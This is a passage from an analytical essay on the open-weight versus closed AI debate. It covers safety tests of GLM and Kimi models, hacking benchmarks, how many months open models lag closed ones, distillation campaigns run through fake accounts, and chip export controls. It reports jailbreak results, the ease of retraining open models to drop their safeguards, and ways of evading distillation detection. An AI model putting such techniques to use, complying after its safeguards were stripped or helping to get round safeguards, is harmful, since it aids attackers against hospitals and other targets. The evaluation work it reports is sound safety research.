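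Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Evidence about what attackers can do with open models changed quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious result. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. In August Z.ai ran the same benchmark on GLM-5.3, which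 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then warned, about three weeks after the company signed the letter, that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyber threats grow much faster.

The disagreement about biology depends largely on how easily attackers can get materials. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments can still hinder attackers by controlling access to materials and equipment, whatever AI models can do. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, long before defences were ready. Both sides want experiments that would help settle this. Amodei wants to measure the danger before release, and Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted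 experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

Any such experiment should compare a model with what attackers already have. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach, known as assessing marginal risk. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, so another open model of the same ability adds little danger, and restricting it would mostly hurt legitimate users. A model far better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks would add much more danger. One can therefore consistently support publishing most models and oppose publishing the most dangerous ones.

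### What outside tests found about safeguards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, examined GLM-5.3's predecessor in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks that asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did.

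GLM-5.2 refused even less often in SaferAI's tests than in CAISI's, probably because the tasks were different. The Next Web reports that it refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both helpful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to stated intentions than to dangerous work, and a criminal doesn't have to state his intentions.

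CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place, so its results understate what an attacker who removed them could get from the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added more protection to GLM-5.3, including systems to screen requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

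The signatories are right that closed models are not safe just because they are closed. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak for every user at once, while users of an open model can keep running the old version.

Because GLM-5.2 is openly available, CAISI could download it and test it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's cooperation. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, CAISI used versions with some safeguards turned off, which only the developers could supply. Outsiders can also build safeguards. Mistral, for example, has published a small model that screens text and images for other systems. A hospital might well add it to a chatbot, but a criminal group would leave it out.

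### Who profits from each position

Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, so companies that run open models could eventually become its main customers. Cloud companies can rent out machines to run open models, no matter who developed them. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones, and its president welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models.

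Closed developers have the opposite interest, because a free model that is nearly as good limits what they can charge. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Amodei denies that this is Anthropic's goal, and his denial is more credible because he opposed a ban that would have helped the company. But action against chip exports and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

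Google's and OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain, because the letter defends products that compete with their own. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may offer. Both companies also gave up little by signing, since the letter did not oblige them to publish their best models.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks that interests drive most of this debate but finds good arguments for openness, including privacy and academic research. The profits of Nvidia and Anthropic don't determine whether Nvidia's account of the Hugging Face break-in is true or how dangerous biological attacks are. CAISI sells neither chips nor models, and its findings support parts of both cases. Commercial motives are more useful for predicting what companies will do than for judging their claims. A cloud company that earns money whenever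 a customer runs an open model has little reason to turn that customer away, even if its managers agree with Amodei.

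## How soon withheld capabilities appear in downloadable models

A closed developer's refusal delays the criminal group only until a downloadable model has the same ability. Several estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in method.

### From scores to months

To calculate the lag, a researcher gives an open-weight model a set of tests, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well, and subtracts one release date from the other. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, so the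 lag was 64 days.

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag on release day is therefore the shortest wait in a cycle. Suppose a new open-weight model arrives every 90 days and always matches the closed models of 64 days before. An ability that closed models gained 64 days before an open release reaches the public in 64 days. One gained a day later misses that release and arrives with the next, after about 153 days. The average wait is about 109 days. In general, if the lag at release is *L* and open releases come *T* days apart, waits range from *L* to *L* + *T* and average *L* + *T*/2.

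Raschka's figures for individual models are all lags at release.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

These five show no steady trend, and a different set of tests could change their order. Llama's 71 days are counted from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, so on this index Llama had caught up with GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gets a different result. It averages four benchmarks, each scaled so that the best model of the period scores 100. Llama got 86 and GPT-4o about 95. On that measure, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a wait of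 seven months instead of ten weeks.

### General ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. It put the average at four months for January to May 2026.

These are averages over days, so they include the wait between releases, which Raschka's release-day figures leave out. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To decide whether the closed model was clearly better, they repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results, recalculated every model's score, and counted how often the open-weight model scored higher. If it did so in at least 5 percent of the samples, they treated it as having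 plausibly caught up.

That test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass it with a slightly lower score than the closed model's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi's plausible range was 148 to 159, so the two-point difference could easily be noise. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six. That change is larger than the apparent increase from three months to four, so the increase is weak evidence that open-weight models were losing ground.

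The gap in points suggests that the stricter figure may be more accurate. Open-weight models trailed by eight points on average, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

A Mozilla report also put the lag at four months for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Other tests give longer lags. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and found that open-weight models were about seven months behind.

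Open-weight models lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret than on tests whose questions anyone can read. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Epoch AI mentions the same pattern as a reason its own figures may be too low. A plausible explanation is that developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their scores on well-known public tests, which helps less on questions they haven't seen.

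The forum post also shows how much these numbers depend on judgement. It matches models by the score thresholds they pass. In the comments, a reader calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would be five months behind one group of closed models and eight or nine months behind another, depending on the threshold. The reply agreed and conceded that some thresholds were judgement calls.

Private tests probably better predict what a model could do for the criminal group, because no developer has tuned a model for one particular hospital's software. But a model that does badly on private tests can still be dangerous to real targets. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had only just published, so it could not have memorised the answers.

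### Hacking

General scores are weak evidence of how soon a specific dangerous ability will reach downloadable models. AISI has measured this lag most thoroughly for hacking, using two kinds of test.

In a July 2026 study, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, eight usually call for at least ten years' experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model got five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

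The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To take it over, a model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new.

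Long tasks can magnify small differences between models because one failed step can end the attempt. A model that completes each step 99 percent of the time gets through all 32 in about 72 percent of attempts (0.99³²), while a model that completes each step 95 percent of the time does so in only 19 percent. Two models with almost equal scores on short tasks might therefore score very differently on the network. AISI still gives the network less weight than short tasks, because it has far fewer such simulations and because a model that stalls may be bad at long-range planning rather than at hacking.

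From these results, AISI estimated that the lag had shrunk to four to seven months. It warned that the estimate was not a prediction of how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two closed models had appeared in April 2026 with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

Kimi K3 showed how much such a jump matters. It was only 95 days behind by Raschka's general measure, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, found it far behind at hacking. It reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack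 ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

The two findings are compatible because, just after closed models make a big jump, an open-weight model can be a few months behind yet much less capable. The lag in months shows how long people may have to prepare, and the difference in scores reflects how much of a disadvantage an attacker relying on open-weight models has in the meantime.

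Open-weight models then followed the spring's jump fairly quickly. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and in October Barry put it six to seven months behind on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model performed about as well as a closed model from June. Moonshot had published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed roughly the same since July, although both had become much more capable.

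For this comparison, AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. One was a small company network with live antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot released it. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had cut hacking material from Kimi's training data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The lag might have been shorter if it had not.

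These results fit the prediction drawn from party gatekeeping that abilities withheld by closed developers would keep appearing in downloadable models within months, and that the delay would not lengthen. But the record is short, because AISI's earliest estimate covers models from 2025. The strongest evidence against the prediction would be an ability that stayed out of open-weight models for three years, and no hacking ability in these tests is that old.

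An index that averages many abilities can hide the shortest lag on a seriously harmful one, and that lag matters most to anyone planning defences or relying on refusal. If open-weight models are seven months behind at attacking whole networks and four months behind at short tasks, a hospital has four months to prepare for attacks that require only short tasks.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

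Most of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Developers have their models earlier, sometimes much earlier, so the true lag is longer than measured.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, gives it to selected defenders in March and sells it to everyone from June. An open-weight model matches it in September. The usual method counts from the start of general sales and gives a lag of three months. But the defenders had the model for six months before an unrestricted equivalent appeared, and the developer had it for eight. If general sales had started in March, the measured lag would have been six months, even though the open-weight model would still have arrived in September.

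The bias grows as companies become more cautious about releasing models. If every closed developer stopped releasing new models, open-weight models would soon appear to have caught up, while the unreleased models might be further ahead than before. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it notes that leading companies hold back some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

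The true delay before withheld capabilities appear in downloadable models is longer than the published figures, which strengthens the case for staged release. But the months missing from those figures help defenders only if the developer shares the model with them or at least warns them about it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The estimates also leave out abilities that no open-weight model has matched yet, since their lag can't be calculated. In July, for example, Kimi K3 could not produce a single ExploitBench attack of the most serious kind, so the lag for that ability was still growing. This tends to skew the estimates toward short lags, because the longest ones have not ended.

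Other choices make the lag look longer than it is. People could use Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's servers from 23 October, 12 days before they could download it, and counting from then gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. An open-weight model can also improve after its release, as users train it further or build better tools around it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

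### What it takes to run a downloaded model

The criminal group can't use a published model until it has somewhere to run the model. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than any home computer has. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning about three trillion parameters. A trillion-parameter model fits on thirteen H100 chips, so this one needs about 40, or five standard eight-chip servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality.

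Renting 40 chips is not expensive for an organised group. At $3 an hour per chip, they would cost $120 an hour, or $5,760 for the 48 hours Epoch AI allowed for each attack on Firefox. The group would also need someone who knows how to set up a model across several servers, and a compute provider that did not question it closely.

Most users pay a company that already runs the model instead of running it themselves. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The hosting company can turn a customer away, but the customer can then try another host.

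In AISI's July figures, a full-length attack attempt on the 32-step network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the least successful, so comparing prices per attempt can be misleading. AISI therefore also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running a model on rented chips might pay more.

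An attacker must also pay for failures. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each costs $46, a success costs $460 on average. Faisal reports that by December AISI put the cost at about $42 per successful run for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable model attacking better-defended networks. A human expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours that the July network takes. Money is therefore unlikely to stop anyone who has the model and a place to run it. However, a real company may have staff watching for intruders, which AISI's July network did not.

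Eventually attackers may not need a compute provider. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Google's Gemma 4, for example, has 31 billion parameters, which at half a byte each take up less than 16 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming card. This implies a second, later deadline, when a model of that size can carry out an attack and cloud companies' checks on customers won't stop attackers who run it on their own computers.

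A dangerous ability may pass through three stages. For the first few months, only closed developers have it, and their refusals can work. Then it appears in very large open-weight models, and for perhaps another six months most attackers still need to rent chips to use it. After about a year, it may run on a home computer. During the second stage, compute providers could refuse customers they distrust, if they notice such small orders.

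The one-year estimate dates from August 2025 and rests on general benchmarks. Small models could take longer to complete a 32-step attack than to match a benchmark score, because they store less knowledge and may fail to keep track of a long task. No comparable measurement exists for long hacking tasks carried out by models running on home computers.

### Reasons to expect a wider gap

The most obvious reason is computing power. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their developers have to compete with far fewer chips.

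However, a large advantage in chips does not by itself make the lag grow. If costs fall at a steady rate, as Amodei guessed, a constant ratio of resources produces a constant lag. The lag would grow only if the ratio rose or if Chinese developers stopped doing better than their share of chips would predict. Distillation may be one reason they do better now, and American companies are trying to prevent it.

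Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead of open-weight ones by mid-2026, given how much more compute their developers had. Lambert thinks open-weight developers are very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, but that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than their scores suggest. If so, some of the extra compute may already have improved closed models in ways that the usual benchmarks don't measure.

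Closed developers may also gain an advantage that competitors can't copy from published papers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that these developers could train their models continuously on user feedback. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees which answers people accept and which tasks fail, but a developer that publishes its weights doesn't get this data from people who run the model elsewhere.

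Faster progress at the frontier would widen the capability gap between closed and open-weight models even if the lag in months stayed the same. A model four months behind trails by four points if closed models gain one point a month on some index, and by eight if they gain two. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index in the autumn of 2026 with a score above the earlier trend. If such jumps continue, closed models could give defenders much better tools than attackers have, even if open-weight models match each jump as quickly as before.

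### Reasons to expect a narrower one

In hacking, however, AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, then stayed about the same. In general ability, the best open-weight model of November 2026 had the shortest lag at release of any model in Raschka's table.

A trend in the gap between closed and open-weight models should cover several releases from each side, but people have often drawn conclusions from only a few months of releases. In the late summer and early autumn of 2026, American companies released one flagship after another while Chinese developers released mostly smaller models. 佘 (2026), a Chinese technology columnist, writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many observers concluded the gap was growing again and that Chinese progress had depended on distillation all along. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was then released, the difference between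 the best closed and open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index fell from 12 points to 3. The columnist takes this as proof that Chinese developers do not depend on distillation, though one model is not enough to prove that.

Optimists about open-weight models have made the same mistake. Dborin's *Prediction* extended the past trend on an Artificial Analysis index and forecast that an open-weight model would match the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. A lag can shrink from a year to a few months because followers learn from leaders, but it reaches zero only if a developer achieves new abilities at least as early as the leaders and then releases the weights.

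Few companies have a commercial reason to do that. Lambert argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open-weight models in what Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". Customers pay a premium for the newest abilities, and that revenue helps fund the next model. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the price of that task falls sharply. The lag could stay at a few months for years, and Lambert thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on technical skill.

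The lag depends on a small number of publishers. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had decided earlier in the year to keep their best models closed, the lag would have been about six months instead of three, though only for new abilities.

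## Whether excluded actors can copy models or obtain compute another way

If progress depended only on computing power, a Chinese developer with a tenth as much as OpenAI would be about 20 months behind it. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind. Skill and published research explain some of the difference, but Chinese developers have also found ways around American suppliers. They can train on the answers of American models, buy smuggled chips, rent chips in other countries or use chips made in China. A government could also steal a finished model's weights and avoid paying to train one.

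### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the new model learns to imitate that too. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the new model's answers, then use the grades to train the new model.

The developer gets the model's answers but not its weights, so it still needs a capable model to start from. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed the importance of the starting model in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had learned ChatGPT's style without its knowledge, and they had barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

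Reasoning seems to transfer better. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when the same starting model learned by trial and error instead. DeepSeek owned R1, so this distillation was legitimate.

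Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The last two columns of the table below are rough calculations that assume 2,000 tokens per exchange and Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens.

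| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Text obtained | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion tokens | $6,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion tokens | $136,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion tokens | $520,000 |
| Alibaba | 29 million | 58 billion tokens | $1.2 million |

These are small amounts of text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times what it allegedly took from Claude. Distillation on this scale could improve a model after pre-training but could not replace pre-training. It is also so cheap that price will not deter anyone. The main obstacle is access, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

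Resellers get around that obstacle by opening accounts in bulk. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed its Chinese clients' prompts with other customers' requests, and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account over a couple of months. A busy programmer could send more, so Anthropic cannot detect such campaigns by looking at one account at a time. It searches for many accounts that send similar prompts about the same narrow skill, share payment methods or are active at the same times. It also shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies, and has tightened checks on the types of account that resellers most often abuse.

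A developer can also make its answers less useful for training other models. Some companies already show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, though Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct the full reasoning. This defence is limited because an answer that helps a customer solve a hard problem will also help a competitor's model learn to solve it.

In April 2026 the US government issued a memo accusing China of copying AI models on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several means of access to avoid detection, according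 to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied the accusation and that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more cautious than the White House, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

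Outsiders have little evidence to settle the dispute. A model's habits rarely prove where it learned them, because any developer that trains on the web will absorb some text written by Claude and ChatGPT. Account records are better evidence. In February Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That makes the February accusations fairly credible, but Anthropic holds the records and competes with the companies it accuses. The accusations also cover a period before Kimi K3 was trained.

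Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation shortens the open-weight lag. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends on distillation "in significant part". The best evidence from other sources comes from two releases after American companies made distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the safeguards seem to have contributed to a delay of a month or two. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro eight months after Anthropic announced its countermeasures, with a lag of only 64 days. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months, but these two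 cases don't suggest that they would be years behind without it.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, they would fill four clusters of 30,000, each able to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. At $30,000 each, the 140,000 chips would be worth about $4 billion. Amodei thought a country could hide $1 billion of chips but not $10 billion, so this amount falls between his two figures.

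Court cases confirm that some chip smuggling is large-scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Houston company and its owner, who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. That case covers perhaps 5,000 chips, under 4 percent of the median estimate for the number smuggled in a single year. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. A year earlier, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have gone on to China. More prosecutions could mean that smuggling is growing or that investigators are getting better at finding it.

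Some chips may have reached Chinese companies without smuggling. After the government stopped enforcing its worldwide licensing system in May 2025, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia still needed a licence. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued guidance a year later saying that such subsidiaries had needed one since 2023. In the meantime, some may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are two generations ahead of the chips that the original controls targeted.

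Several countermeasures would make diversion easier to notice, including the location checks that Ansari describes. The government already attaches conditions to some legal sales. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter seeking a licence must have every shipment tested by an independent laboratory, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. These conditions help stop legal buyers from passing on access, but smugglers avoid them by not applying for a licence.

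### Rented data centres abroad

Chinese developers can rent chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. Chinese companies will have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this way in 2026, according to South China Morning Post figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). They openly owned roughly 900,000 at the end of 2025. Renting may therefore have doubled the computing power available to them, which would make it a much more important route than smuggling. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it predates the rule the US government adopted in November.

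Intermediaries can make the real customer hard to identify. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The White House also alleged in July that Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*).

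The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. Its purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent them to a Chinese developer. That is well above the rule's cut-off of about 760, so an exporter that knows of the plan needs a licence. Morrison Foerster explains how the rule also covers several obvious ways to avoid this:

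- If the operator divides the chips among several linked data centres, they count together.
- If it first rents them to a Japanese company and later switches to the Chinese one, the change of use needs a licence.
- If a foreign company builds the chips into its own servers, the servers are still covered.

The government imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought those countries posed a high risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American parent companies are exempt. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the cut-off have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious mainly for operators that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

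The cut-off restricts training far more than use. With 760 H100s, a Chinese company could complete about a fortieth of a 10²⁶-operation training run in three months, but it could run 19 copies of a three-trillion-parameter model. It might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. Success would depend on how well the operators checked their customers and whether the company could train a model across sites with slow connections between them.

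Early signs suggest the rule is affecting the market. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, though new supply could also explain the drop.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told reporters that it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. That would delay the public's access to new abilities even if each release were as close to the frontier as before. If each release is two months behind the frontier, a new ability takes an average of five months to become downloadable when releases are six months apart, and eight months when they are a year apart. The increase would be smaller if other developers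 published models in between, though Z.ai expects the new restrictions to delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

A different calculation gives a similar delay. If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer that loses half its computing power falls behind by another six months (log₄ 2 = ½ year). Adding that to a lag of about three months gives a gap of about nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Both estimates are uncertain, so their agreement may be a coincidence. But a nine-month gap would be far shorter than the years that durable control requires.

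### Chips made in China

Chinese developers can also use domestic chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022. In total, Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

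Export controls on lithography machines are the main reason Huawei's AI chips lag behind Nvidia's. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC can. To compensate, Huawei plans to make larger chips, connect 8,192 of them into a single system, and eventually stack layers of circuits. But larger chips have more defects, and chips that are far apart in a large system exchange data more slowly. Stacking will not reach Huawei's Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to stack better circuits. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until then.

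Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips filled the buildings. Horinger is probably one of the largest data centres in China, but its estimated capacity is around 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

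The same 81,000 would still let Horinger complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about five weeks, if Ascend chips worked together as efficiently as H100s. China's inferior chips therefore make it unlikely to overtake the leading developers, but they don't stop it from training models that would have been at the frontier a year or two ago, and such models might be enough for a reckless actor.

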